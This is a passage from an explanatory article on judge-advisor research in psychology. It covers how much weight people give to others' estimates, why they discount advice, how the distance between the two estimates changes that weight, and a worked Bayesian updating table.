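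The formula's assumptions also matter. If judge and advisor share a bias, such as usually dating events too late, they will bracket the truth less often, much as if their errors were correlated. The best weight also depends on which errors do more harm. Someone estimating the drive to an airport would rather arrive early than miss the flight, so they may not want the weight that minimises squared error. *Forecast combinations* reports that the optimal weights depend strongly on such asymmetries.

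Even when the assumptions hold, the judge has to know the standard deviations and the correlation. Forecasters estimate them from past data, which Yaniv's students did not have. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes the repeated finding that, even with such data, simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones. Estimates of the optimal weight can vary so much from sample to sample that they end up further from the true optimum than 0.5 is. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) explains that the problem is clearest when the true optimum is 0.5, because estimating the weight can then only add noise.

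### Averaging, choosing and weighting

A judge who can't calculate the best weight can still follow a simple rule, either averaging the two estimates or using only the one that seems more accurate. Soll and Larrick's PAR model, published in 2009, compares these two rules. The better rule depends on the probability that the judge correctly identifies the more accurate person (P), the difference in ability (A) and how much the two estimates repeat the same information (R).

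Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the advisor's 10, and the errors are independent. Averaging the two estimates gives a typical error of 11.2. Choosing one gives 10 if the judge picks the advisor's estimate and 20 if the judge picks their own. To do better by choosing, the judge must therefore correctly identify the advisor as more accurate at least 88% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging gives 13.2 and the judge needs to be right only 68% of the time. If the standard deviations are 15 and 10 and the errors are independent, averaging gives 9.0, which is better than the advisor's 10, so even a judge who always knew who was more accurate should average.

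Soll and Larrick concluded that people should average the two estimates in most situations and choose one only when the difference in ability is large and easy to see, especially if the two people also share a bias. But *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that participants in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose one estimate in nearly half of all cases and averaged in about 20%. Those who often averaged were usually more accurate than those who often chose.

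Choosing would make sense if people were good at recognising the better answer. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, tested this with people's own estimates. They asked 285 students in Basel twenty questions with percentage answers, such as how much of the world's population aged 15 or over can read and write. The students answered each question twice, then saw both answers and gave a final one. When they did something other than combine the two answers, they were no more accurate than the average of the two. This was so even though they had come up with both answers themselves, whereas a judge normally knows less about the advisor's reasons than about their own.

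However, many participants in the experiment behind *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* took a weighted average fairly consistently rather than choosing one estimate. Their questions were all versions of one judgment about the proportion of a colour, whereas Soll and Larrick's questions varied, which may have prompted people to switch strategies. Soll and Larrick also gave no feedback after each question, so their participants may have been less sure which strategy worked.

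The PAR model leaves out the remaining roughly 30% of responses, in which people combined the estimates with unequal weights. Bednarik and Schultze asked whether unequal weighting is a good strategy when the judge misjudges the advisor's relative accuracy. In their model, the judge misestimates the ratio of the advisor's error variance to their own by some factor, then uses the weight that would be optimal if that estimate were correct. The following figures come from applying their equations to the same judge and advisor, with standard deviations of 20 and 10 and independent errors.

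| How the judge sees the ratio | Weight on advice | Error when weighting | Error when averaging | Error when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.80 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 3 times too favourable to the judge | 0.57 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 5 times too favourable to the judge | 0.44 | 12.0 | 11.2 | 20.0 |

A judge who overrates their relative accuracy by a factor of three still recognises that the advisor is more accurate, so choosing one of the two estimates works well. At a factor of five, the judge believes they are more accurate and keeps their own estimate, which doubles the error. A judge who weights the estimates makes the same misjudgment, but their error grows far less because they still give the advice some weight.

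Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting beats averaging when the judge and advisor differ at least moderately in ability and the judge has a rough idea of the difference. For example, if the judge's error is 50% larger than the advisor's, weighting is better even when the judge misjudges the difference by 50% in either direction. Averaging is safer when the difference is small or hard to detect. They also considered a judge who averages until one person seems three times as accurate and then uses that person's estimate. Weighting did better than this strategy over a wide range of conditions, mainly because choosing the wrong person leads to such large errors.

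This conflicts with forecasters' experience that equal weights are hard to beat, but a forecaster with twenty models has to estimate many weights, and the mistakes add up, while a judge with one advisor has to estimate only one. Bednarik and Schultze also assume unbiased, independent errors, and a judge who wrongly assumes independence can give the advice too little weight. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 20, the advisor's have one of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.5, such a judge would give the advice a weight of 0.8 when the best weight is 1. In this example, the mistake raises the typical error only slightly, from 10 to 10.6.

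### How much discounting costs

Yaniv's first study indicates roughly how much accuracy people lose by discounting advice. The 30 students and their advisors came from the same population, and the advisors were slightly more accurate, with a mean error of 49.6 years compared with the students' 56.2. Equal weighting would have been reasonable, but the students gave the advice a weight of only 0.27.

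Yaniv also used the correct answers to calculate the best weight for the advice on each question. On the Suez question it would be 36/75, or 0.48, since a student at 1905 had to move 36 of the 75 years towards K's date to reach 1869. These weights averaged 0.44, 0.17 more than the students gave. An average below 0.5 is a little surprising, because the advisors were more accurate on average. One possible reason is that the best weight on each question depends only on the relative size of the two errors. If the students were usually a bit closer to the truth but occasionally made enormous mistakes, they could have the larger mean error and still deserve more weight on a typical question.

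With the advice, the students' mean error fell to 44.8 years. Yaniv calculated that giving the advice 0.17 more weight on every question would have reduced the error by a further 3 to 6%, to about 43 years, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). By this calculation, the students had already obtained about 86% of the available improvement. Yaniv concludes that considering a second opinion at all matters more than the exact weight it receives.

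The shape of the error curve explains why the loss was so small. Near the best weight the curve is almost flat, and the variance rises only with the square of the distance from it. If a judge always gives the advice a weight of *w* and the optimum is *w\**, then, measured in squared error,

share of the possible improvement lost = (1 − *w*/*w\**)²

With an equally able advisor, a judge who always gives advice the pooled average weight of 0.39 loses only about 5% of the possible benefit of advice, and one who gives it 0.27 loses 21%. If the best weight is Yaniv's 0.44, a judge at 0.27 loses 15%, close to the 14% calculated from the students' answers.

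Giving advice too little weight does more harm when the advisor is much better than the judge. If the optimal weight is 0.8, a judge who uses 0.39 loses 26% of the possible improvement, and one who uses 0.27 loses 44%. A patient who gives a good doctor's estimate the same weight as a classmate's could therefore lose a substantial part of the possible improvement. A judge can also give advice too much weight. If the advisor is so poor that the optimal weight is 0.2, a judge who uses 0.39 loses 90% of the possible improvement, and any weight above 0.4 is worse than ignoring the advice.

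These figures assume that the judge uses the same weight every time. With an equally able advisor, a judge who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice gets 84% of the possible improvement. A judge who fully adopts the advice on a random 30% of questions gets none, because the advisor's estimates are on average no more accurate than the judge's own.

This is also a reason to doubt that Yaniv's students had only 3 to 6% left to gain. Adding 0.17 to every weight pushes a student who had adopted K's date past it, and barely moves a student who had refused the advice. Another policy, such as always averaging, might have helped more. The advice reduced the students' errors by 20%, whereas averaging two independent and equally accurate estimates would reduce them by 29%. But students' mistakes about history are probably correlated, in which case averaging would reduce their errors by less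 than 29%.

### What judges learn from advice

All these calculations treat each question separately. But a student who overestimates the distance from London to Rome and then sees an advisor's much lower figure may also give a lower estimate for Paris to Madrid. Schultze and colleagues tested for this kind of learning in three experiments and found that it improved accuracy more than revising the original answer did.

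In the first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. They answered ten questions without advice and then twenty more, on which some students got advice from earlier participants and others answered twice without advice. Some advised students had the same advisor throughout and others had a different one each time, but this made no significant difference.

In the second phase, the final estimates of students without advice were off by an average of 71% of the true distance. Students with advice were off by 47% in their initial estimates, made before they saw any advice on that question, and by 43% in their final ones. Revising an answer after seeing the advice accounted for only about 5 of the 28 percentage points between the two groups' final estimates. Schultze and colleagues attribute the rest, 83% of the benefit, to learning.

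In the second experiment, 132 students guessed the weights of objects such as a hammer and an umbrella, which they could see but not touch. The advisor had come first, 31st or last out of 61 people in an earlier test, and the judges knew the rank. In the third experiment, judges guessed distances again, with advice from either the best or the worst of 76 earlier participants. Half of the judges knew how good their advisor was.

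| Task and advisor | Final error without advice | Initial error after earlier advice | Final error with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances, typical advisors | 71% | 47% | 43% |
| Weights, best advisor | 201% | 84% | 62% |
| Weights, middling advisor | 201% | 120% | 115% |
| Distances, best advisor | 58% | 34% | 26% |

(In the last row, the figure without advice comes from the same judges' practice questions, since the third experiment had no separate group without advice.)

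Learning accounted for about three quarters or more of the improvement in every row. Judges who had the best advisor reduced the error of their initial estimates from 56% to 37% even when they weren't told the advisor's rank. Bad advice did little damage. The worst advisor in the weight task was wrong by 523% on average, but judges who heard from this advisor were not significantly less accurate than those who had no advice.

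Schultze and colleagues think the advice gave judges a sense of scale. Someone whose estimates are nearly always higher than the advisor's can lower all of them without knowing any particular distance. Very bad advice may have done little harm because judges could see it was implausible.

The share attributed to learning probably depends on a few very poor estimators. In the first experiment, the worst judge was wrong by 458% on average, and one such person can raise a whole group's mean error. A sense of scale is especially useful to such people. Among students who received advice, 64% improved between the two phases, compared with 55% of those who received none. That difference is much smaller than the difference in mean errors.

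How much of the benefit of advice is credited to learning and how much to weighting also depends on which the researchers count first. They measured the benefit of weighting after the judges had learned from earlier advice, when their estimates had less error left to correct. A judge who had learned nothing would have started further from the truth, so the same move towards the advice could have removed more error.

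Learning of this kind should also depend on the task. A judge who overestimates every distance can correct all the estimates together, but a student who learns that K dates the Suez Canal to 1830 learns little about the dates of other events. Schultze and colleagues expect weighting to matter more where the judge and the advisor already understand the task equally well. Yaniv's students couldn't have improved their initial estimates in this way, because they gave all fifteen before they saw any advice.

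## Why people give advice too little weight

People underuse what others know in many kinds of task, not only when they estimate dates or distances. In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on five experimental tasks. They found 45 studies in which people gave other people's information too little weight and four in which they gave it too much, and concluded that no single explanation fully accounts for the pattern. Psychologists have proposed at least five explanations for why people discount advice in judge-advisor experiments, and these lead to different predictions about when people will discount it less.

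### The explanations and what they predict

Yaniv attributes discounting to judges having their own thoughts about the question but only a number from the advisor. The student who dated the Suez Canal to 1905 might remember a history lesson, but doesn't know why K said 1830. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) distinguish two versions of this explanation. In the rational version, judges rely on the reasons that led them to their estimate, so they should discount less when they no longer have access to those reasons. In the biased version, judges look for support for whichever answer they think is theirs, so discounting should take time to develop, and judges who think longer should discount more.

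Judges may also think they are better than the advisor. If this explains why they underweight advice, a judge who regards the advisor as an equal should average the two estimates, and a judge who knows the advisor is better should move more than halfway toward the advice.

Another explanation is anchoring, in which the judge starts from their own estimate, adjusts it towards the advice and stops too soon. This can happen whatever the judge thinks of the advisor. It predicts many small shifts, and no discounting when the judge has no initial estimate.

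Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur*, argue that judges discount advice because of a combination of confidence in their own estimate and low trust in the advice. Trust is often low because the experimenter has told judges almost nothing about the advisor. Lower confidence or greater trust should therefore increase the weight they give it.

Trouche and colleagues favour an evolutionary explanation, which they call vigilant conservatism. Other people have their own interests, so it is safer to discount what they say unless they seem especially trustworthy or offer good arguments. This explains the purpose of discounting, not the mental process behind it, so it could be true alongside any of the other explanations. Unlike them, it predicts that judges will discount advice even when they have no reasons for their own answer and don't think they are better than the advisor.

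### When neither estimate is the judge's own

In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) had participants either combine two other people's estimates or revise their own after seeing someone else's. Both tasks call for the same arithmetic, and participants got identical feedback about how accurate past judgments had been. They averaged when combining but often ignored the advice when revising. Larrick and Soll showed that many people don't understand why averaging works, but this can't be the main reason for discounting if people average readily when neither estimate is theirs.

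Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* describes a study by Soll and Mannes in which judges estimated how many points per game basketball teams scored, using other statistics about the teams. Soll and Mannes paired the judges with advisors who were better than they were at the task, equally good or worse. Judges gave better advisors more weight, but still gave their own estimates more weight than the advice.

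Soll and Mannes also tested two of the explanations and concluded that neither was adequate. Taking away the statistics behind judges' first estimates did not reduce discounting, although it should have if judges were relying on their original reasons. Judges overrated their ability relative to the advisors', but they still discounted the advice after the researchers controlled for this.

Neither test is conclusive. A judge can remember a statistic that is no longer on the screen. Ability ratings only roughly measure people's beliefs about themselves, so controlling for the ratings removes only part of those beliefs' effect.

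Another way to test Yaniv's explanation is to show judges the evidence the advisor had. In *Seeing Things Differently*, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025) asked people to estimate the number of objects in a jar seen from one of five angles between the side and the top. The angle matters a good deal. Flat disks, for example, are easier to count from the side, and cylinders from above. In a preliminary experiment, 200 people compared pairs of views and generally preferred the ones that led to more accurate estimates.

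In the main experiment, 275 judges made an estimate, then saw the advisor's estimate and an empty jar from the advisor's angle. They gave the advice more weight when the advisor had the better view, but were still biased towards their own estimates. Judges can therefore consider an advisor's evidence and still discount the advice. However, seeing the advisor's view doesn't show how the advisor reached the estimate, and an advisor who gives reasons may have more influence.

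### Answers that only seemed to be the judge's own

If judges favour their own estimate because of the reasons behind it, they should still favour it when it is labelled as someone else's. Harvey and Harries tested this in 2004 by asking judges to combine forecasts from four advisors. One forecast was either the judge's own earlier forecast or another person's, and the researchers labelled it as one or the other, sometimes falsely. Judges gave more weight to their own forecast, however it was labelled, and to another person's forecast that they believed was their own, than to a forecast correctly labelled as someone else's.

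Trouche and colleagues set the two cues against each other. They asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their answers again, each next to an answer from "another participant". On one or two questions, the researchers switched the answers. In one experiment, someone who had said 84 for Japan and 68 for Russia would then see 68 as their own answer for Japan and 84 as the other participant's. If they still had reasons for their first answer, they should go back to 84, which would look like a very high weight on advice.

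| Experiment | Weight on ordinary questions | Weight on switched questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An arbitrary number in place of the judge's answer | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. The judge's answers for two countries exchanged | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. The same, with both numbers lowered by one | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4. The same as 3, answering as quickly as possible | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The weight stayed below 0.5 throughout, so calling a number "yours" is enough to make people favour it. At the second experiment's average of 0.26, the person in the example would settle on about 72 years for Japan, much closer to the number they were told was theirs than to the answer they had actually given.

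These figures cover only the participants who did not report noticing the switch, who made up between about two thirds and five sixths of each sample. Participants with a good reason to think that the Japanese live a long time were probably more likely to notice, and so be excluded. The experiments show that people can discount advice without having reasons for their own opinion, but they may underestimate how much reasons matter when people have them.

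Judges gave the supposed advice somewhat more weight on switched questions in the first three experiments. The original reasons may have influenced them, but Trouche and colleagues suggest that the cause was repetition. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, and the supposed advice was a number the judge had already given.

The fourth experiment was meant to test the biased version of Yaniv's explanation by leaving judges no time to invent reasons. But judges in a hurry still took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds in the second experiment, and five seconds is long enough to think of a reason. Judges who took longer did not discount advice more, which is better evidence against this version.

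These experiments don't rule out anchoring, although Trouche and colleagues doubt it because anchors usually have only short-lived effects. Judges could start from any number labeled as their own answer, whoever produced it. Anchoring might also explain why Soll and Mannes's participants averaged other people's estimates, since neither estimate was an obvious starting point. However, Wang and Du point to experiments in which judges discounted advice they received before seeing the question, when they had no initial estimate to adjust. Anchoring also doesn't easily explain why judges reject the advice outright or adopt it completely on a large share of trials.

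### Confidence and trust

Wang and Du tested their own explanation with photographs of a glass full of coins. Fifty people took part in the first study, 94 in the second and 104 in the third. They estimated the number of coins in six photographs, saw an advisor's estimates and answered again. They also rated their confidence in their own estimates and their trust in the advice on similar scales from 0 to 6.

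The first study gave judges no information about the advisor. In the second, some judges saw blurred photographs, which should have made them less sure of themselves. The third described the advisor as either trained and capable or untrained and of average accuracy.

| Condition | Confidence in own estimate | Trust in advice | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown advisor | 3.43 | 2.22 | 0.24 |
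| Clear photographs | 3.52 | 3.37 | 0.36 |
| Blurred photographs | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.45 |
| Novice advisor | 3.01 | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| Expert advisor | 3.22 | 3.88 | 0.51 |

In the first study, confidence and trust together accounted for about half of the variation between judges in how much weight they gave advice. The judges' confidence, at 3.43, was only slightly above the middle of the scale, although Wang and Du describe them as very confident. It was mainly their trust that was low.

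The two attitudes help explain why some judges take more advice than others, but not why judges on average give advice so little weight. Judges shown blurred photographs trusted the advice more than their own estimates but still gave it less than half the weight. Based on the first study's regression, a judge who scored 3 on both scales, and so rated the two estimates as equally good, would give the advice a weight of only about 0.33.

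It is also unclear how much trust affects the weight judges give advice, and how much the reverse is true. Judges filled in the trust questionnaire after giving their final answers, so someone who had just rejected the advice had a motive to call it poor. The experiment with experts and novices is better evidence that trust matters, because the researchers varied how they described the advisor. However, the expert's advice was also more accurate, so the description was not the only difference.

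### An experiment with known advisors

In most of these experiments, the judge has some excuse for discounting advice, such as not knowing how good the advisor is. Zonca and colleagues tried to remove these excuses in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026). Their 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, marked the direction in which some of the dots moved together, and stated the probability that their answer was within 10 degrees of the true direction. They then saw an artificial advisor's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. They did this 54 times with each of seven advisors.

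The researchers built the advisors from each participant's own results. One advisor matched the participant in accuracy, average confidence and how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Each of the other six differed in one of these. For example, a participant who was right half the time would have one advisor who was right 70% of the time and another who was right 30%.

As a benchmark, Zonca and colleagues used a Bayesian model with the same information as the judge. The model started with no assumptions about how accurate the judge or the advisor was, and updated its estimates each time the true direction appeared. On every trial, it calculated the most probable direction from both answers, both confidence ratings and its current estimates. The optimal weight for that trial was the weight on the advice that would have brought the judge to this direction.

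In the first experiment, 46 judges had to learn about the advisors from this feedback. Advice raised the judges' average accuracy from 42% to 51%, but they gave it a mean weight of only 0.36, although the advisors were on average about as accurate as the judges. They gave even the more accurate advisor less than half the weight.

Judges estimated their own accuracy at 55% and the advisors' at 56%, so they were not discounting advice out of a belief that they were more accurate. Both estimates were around ten points too high. Judges also recognised which advisor was more accurate than they were and which was less accurate, though they underestimated the differences. They were much worse at recognising whose confidence was informative.

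In the second experiment, the researchers gave another 43 judges the information the first group had to work out. Before each new advisor, these judges saw their own and the advisor's accuracy and average confidence, and a graph of how confidence differed between right and wrong answers. They still gave the advice a mean weight of 0.35. Their weights were no closer to the optimum overall, although they used differences in confidence slightly better. The table shows how many percentage points their final accuracy fell short of the model's.

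| Advisor compared with the judge | Judges learning from feedback | Judges told the figures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate | 12 | 10 |
| More informative confidence | 8 | 6 |
| The same in every respect | 4 | 4 |
| 20 points less confident | 4 | not significant |
| 20 points more confident | 3 (not significant) | not significant |
| 20 points less accurate | 1 (not significant) | not significant |
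| Uninformative confidence | 0 (not significant) | not significant |

Zonca and colleagues report that judges missed an average of 13% of the accuracy gains, with a range of 2 to 28%. The shortfalls in the table are a different measure, and they average about 5 percentage points for the first experiment. Advice raised accuracy by 9 points in that experiment, so by these figures judges got roughly two thirds of the available improvement. The shortfall was largest when judges had the best advisors.

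Judges gave advice too little weight on average, and they also varied the weight too little. The regression estimates imply that when an advisor was 20 points more accurate, judges raised the weight by about 0.06, compared with about 0.17 in the model. On each trial, judges responded almost as much as they should have to their own confidence, but far too little to the advisor's. Yet they gave too much weight to advisors who were more confident on average without being more accurate.

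These results rule out both ignorance of the advisor's accuracy and a mistaken belief in one's own superiority as the main cause. Overconfidence also explains little of the low average weight. In the first experiment, judges' average confidence was 69%, but only 46% of their initial answers were accurate. Yet across both experiments, the more overconfident half gave advice a weight only about 0.03 lower than the other half did, while the average weight was about 0.15 below the optimum. The third of judges whose weights were closest to the optimum gained 13 points of accuracy from advice, while the third furthest from it gained almost nothing from most advisors.

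Part of Yaniv's explanation could still be right, because the judge had seen the dots and could feel how clear the movement was, but received the advisor's impression only as a line and a percentage. But Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, found discounting even without this difference. In three preregistered experiments, people were much less sensitive to information that others had discovered than to equally relevant information they had discovered themselves. This held when people had to learn the information through discussion, when the experimenter passed it on perfectly, and even when they saw it with their own eyes. In the last case, they didn't have to wonder about hidden reasons or trust anyone's word.

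### Is it sensible to be wary of advice?

Discounting advice may be a reasonable habit that looks like a mistake only in the laboratory. People become more cautious when advisors have a reason to lie. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of players answer the same questions one after the other. When the players competed, advice was more often dishonest and had less influence.

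Jaquiery used simulations to test whether a general habit of discounting advice could evolve. In each simulation, 1,000 agents made 60 estimates each and advised one another. Each agent gave its own estimate a fixed weight. More accurate agents were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherited this weight, occasionally with a small change. The agents could not learn which advisors were good. When advisors were honest and equally able, the population moved over many generations towards weighting advice and their own estimates equally.

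Agents evolved to discount advice when a few of them gave extreme answers on the wrong side of the truth, and also when advice was honest but contained more random error than their own estimates. In a third version, all the agents were honest and equally able, but some expressed the same degree of confidence more strongly than others. Agents then misread one another's advice and again evolved to discount it.

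The size of the effect is less convincing than its direction. Jaquiery reports that simulated agents evolved to give their own estimates 70 to 80% of the weight when only 0.6 to 0.9% of advice was misleading. Under the formula for the optimal weight, however, 0.9% misleading advice of the same kind lowers the best weight on advice only from 0.5 to about 0.47. About 4% of advice would have to be misleading to make the pooled average of 0.39 optimal, and about 14% to make 0.25 optimal. These figures use squared error, which penalises rare large errors more heavily than the absolute error used in the simulations. Careless advice is a better justification for giving advice less weight, since the advisor's errors need only be about 25% larger than the judge's to make 0.39 optimal.

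In the chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery tested whether people respond to the threat of deception. Participants dated historical events with help from two advisors whose advice came from the same computer procedure. Jaquiery told them that the first would give the best advice possible, while the second "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". Participants rated each piece of advice for honesty before giving their final answer. Even when they rated the advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second. The analysis included only 17 people, but an earlier run with the same design gave the same result.

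A second experiment, with 46 people in the analysis, used a new advisor on every question and described whole groups of advisors as honest or possibly deceptive. When participants rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.55 if it came from the honest group and 0.44 if it came from the possibly deceptive group. The evidence for a difference fell just short of the threshold Jaquiery had set. Participants mostly protected themselves by rejecting suspicious advice, giving advice they rated as deceptive a weight of only 0.06.

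Participants in these experiments seem to have given too little weight even to advisors they had good reason to trust. The advice was much more accurate than their own estimates. It was wrong by about 8 years on average in the first experiment, compared with 19 years for the participants, and by about 9 years compared with 15 in the second. If the errors were independent, the best weights would have been roughly 0.85 and 0.74, but participants gave the advice weights of 0.67 and 0.55. They may not have realised how good the advice was.

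Jaquiery found no support for the idea that people discount advice because they can't interpret the advisor's confidence. In one experiment, 33 participants first learned that one advisor habitually sounded surer than the other. They later gave advice the same average weight, 0.26, whether or not they could tell which advisor it came from. Jaquiery suspects that the experiment was too complicated for participants to absorb the difference.

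A judge in an ordinary experiment seems to have little reason to distrust the advisor. Trouche and colleagues note that most "advice" in this research is another participant's answer, which that person never intended as advice. That participant had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. They may have been careless, but so may the judge, who came from the same population.

Judges may more plausibly distrust the experimenter, since psychologists do sometimes deceive their participants. In Yaniv's third study, half of the made-up advice pointed away from the truth. A judge who suspects this kind of deception has a sensible reason to give advice less weight. But this reason should fade when the judge sees the correct answer after every trial and can check how good the advisor is. Zonca and colleagues' judges could do this, and their advisors were openly artificial, with no motive to deceive. Yet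 the average weight on advice stayed well below 0.5, even when the analysis left out the first third of the trials with each advisor.

Jaquiery replies that wariness may be a background assumption too deeply ingrained for a short experiment to change. This might explain how the wariness arose, but it also implies that judges in such an experiment would do better without it. The explanation is also hard to test, because any discounting that remains after an experimenter removes the reasons for suspicion can be attributed to ingrained wariness. Jaquiery concedes that it would not explain why several advisors together get about as much weight as one. Someone guarding against one careless or dishonest stranger should be reassured when several strangers independently agree.

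## How prior opinion and the distance of the advice change the update

Yaniv uses an example to explain why judges might treat distant advice differently from near advice. Someone who thinks two towns are 10 miles apart can treat an advisor's answer of 15 as a small correction. If the advisor says 80, at least one of them must be badly wrong, but the judge can't tell which from the number alone. A judge who blames the advisor should barely change their estimate, while one who thinks the mistake is their own should change it a lot.

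Yaniv expected judges to give distant advice less weight, by analogy with research on persuasion. In a 1966 experiment, Bochner and Insko gave people messages that recommended between eight and zero hours of sleep a night. The fewer hours a message recommended, the smaller the share of the distance people moved from their own opinion towards the recommendation.

Whether a judge should weight near and far advice differently depends on who is more likely to make a large mistake. If the judge knows how large both people's errors usually are, and the errors follow bell curves, the same weight is best for near and far advice, because the formula for the optimal weight doesn't include distance.

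The distance between the judge's and advisor's answers can change the best weight on the advice when people are sometimes only guessing. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 10 years when someone knows a little about an event and 100 years when they are guessing, and the judge guesses on 5% of questions and the advisor on 20%. If their answers are 10 years apart, probably neither is guessing, and the best weight on the advice is 0.48. If their answers are 100 years apart, somebody is almost certainly guessing, most likely the advisor, and the best weight falls to 0.19. If the two guessing rates are swapped, the best weight rises with distance instead, from 0.52 to 0.81. If both guess equally often, it is 0.5 at every distance.

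### Yaniv's two experiments on distance

In Yaniv's second study, 48 students dated 24 historical events and received genuine estimates as advice, some near their own estimates, some far from them and some in between. Yaniv split the students into a more and a less knowledgeable half by the accuracy of their initial estimates. The third study, with 76 participants, used made-up advice at set distances of up to 75 years from the judge's estimate.

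| Study and judges | Near advice | Intermediate advice | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, more knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Study 2, less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Study 3, more knowledgeable | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Study 3, less knowledgeable | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In Study 2, the more and less knowledgeable students did not differ significantly in how they treated near advice, but they differed a great deal on intermediate and far advice. Yaniv suggests that when the disagreement was large, the knowledgeable students thought the advisor was wrong, while the others thought they themselves were. Both reactions would have been reasonable, since the knowledgeable students' initial estimates were off by 35 years on average and the others' by 64. Advice reduced the knowledgeable students' errors by 6% and the others' by 27%.

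Genuine advice also tends to help less knowledgeable judges whatever its distance. If a student's estimated date lies well outside the range of other people's estimates, nearly any estimate the computer picks will point back towards that range, and usually towards the truth. In Study 3, however, half of the advice at each distance pointed away from the right answer. The less knowledgeable judges then gave far advice a weight of only 0.30, and both they and the more knowledgeable judges gave advice less weight as it became more distant.

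Judges in Study 3 gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth, although the computer had produced it by addition or subtraction. They must have known something that they hadn't fully used in their first estimate. Yaniv's explanation is that advice in the right direction brought more supporting memories to mind. However, results for the less knowledgeable half were erratic once Yaniv separated the two directions. These judges gave far advice a weight of 0.29 when it pointed towards the truth and 0.34 when it pointed away, so the steady decline in the table is weaker evidence for them than for the knowledgeable half.

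However, the knowledgeable judges' weights in Study 3 imply that they shifted their estimates by about 5, 12 and 17 years on average, so the advice they weighted least still changed their estimates most.

### Other shapes of the distance effect

Yaniv's three categories could not show what happens when the advice is very close. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which a total of 344 people estimated distances between capitals, the calories in foods or the dates of events. In most of the experiments, the computer generated the advice by raising or lowering the judge's own estimate by 5% to 75%, in steps of 5%. Some experiments went up to 150%.

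As advice got further from the judge's estimate, the weight on it rose steeply, peaked at a distance of about 64%, and then declined slowly. All six experiments showed the rise, but the decline was significant in only three of them and not in the combined data. One experiment copied Yaniv's procedure closely, with historical dates and a different advisor for each question, and still found low weights for near advice. Yaniv probably missed these low weights because the categories were broad.

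Judges gave a low weight to advice close to their own answer mainly because they rejected it, as Himmelstein and Budescu also found for European capitals. In the experiments on capitals and dates, judges kept their own answer about 80% of the time when the advice was closest. Schultze and colleagues suggest that judges treat a small enough difference as no difference.

Advice also affected judges' confidence, which rose most when the advice was close to their initial estimate. In the first experiment, advice more than about 35 to 40% away from that estimate did not raise their confidence.

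The same experiments tested social judgment theory, which underlies Yaniv's prediction. Sherif and Hovland developed the theory to explain attitude change, and it implies that a sufficiently extreme message moves people less, even in absolute terms, than a more moderate one. Schultze and colleagues instead found that judges moved further as the advice became more distant, and only the largest of the calorie experiments clearly showed this increase slowing down. The pattern held even at 150%, though advice more extreme than that might still move judges less.

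Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, found a similar curve when judges could also see the other person's confidence. Their 59 participants answered 15 general knowledge questions. When the two estimates differed by less than about 30%, most people kept their own answer and often became more confident in it. Influence was strongest when the difference was between about 30% and 110%, and weaker beyond that. Confidence also mattered once the difference exceeded about 30%. People who were surer than the other person mostly kept their answer, but when the difference was more than about 110%, even a very confident person often became less sure after hearing from someone equally confident.

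However, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, found that students gave more weight to others' estimates the further these were from their own. They asked 216 students to estimate large quantities and showed them between one and eleven other students' estimates. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports the same result and cites earlier studies that also found it.

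One likely reason for the conflict is that Jayles and colleagues used genuine estimates. A student whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's is often wrong, and may suspect it. Schultze and colleagues constructed each piece of advice from the judge's own answer, so a large distance didn't indicate that the judge knew little. Yaniv's two studies differ in a similar way.

Whether the weight on advice falls with distance can also depend on the scale used to calculate it. Jayles and colleagues used the logarithms of the estimates, because people tend to think about large numbers in orders of magnitude. Suppose a judge says 100 and always moves halfway to the advice on this scale. Advice of 400 takes the judge to 200, and advice of 10,000 takes the judge to 1,000. The weight is 0.5 both times on the logarithmic scale, but on the ordinary scale it falls from 0.33 to 0.09.

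Students also gave more weight to advice above their own estimate than to advice below it. This helped them because people usually underestimate large quantities, so the higher number was more often an improvement.

### A Bayesian has no constant weight

When the judge's estimate is a probability, the judge's prior opinion determines the distance of the advice. The formula for probabilities treats the recommended answer as advice of 100%, so a judge whose prior for that answer is 20% is 80 points from the advice, and one whose prior is 90% is 10 points from it.

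If a question has two possible answers and an advisor is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, the advisor is four times as likely to recommend a given answer when that answer is correct as when it is wrong. If the advisor's mistakes are also unrelated to the judge's, Bayes' rule multiplies the judge's odds on the recommended answer by four.

| Prior in the advised answer | Posterior | Shift | Weight on advice |
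|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6 points | 0.06 |
| 20% | 50% | 30 points | 0.375 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 0.6 |
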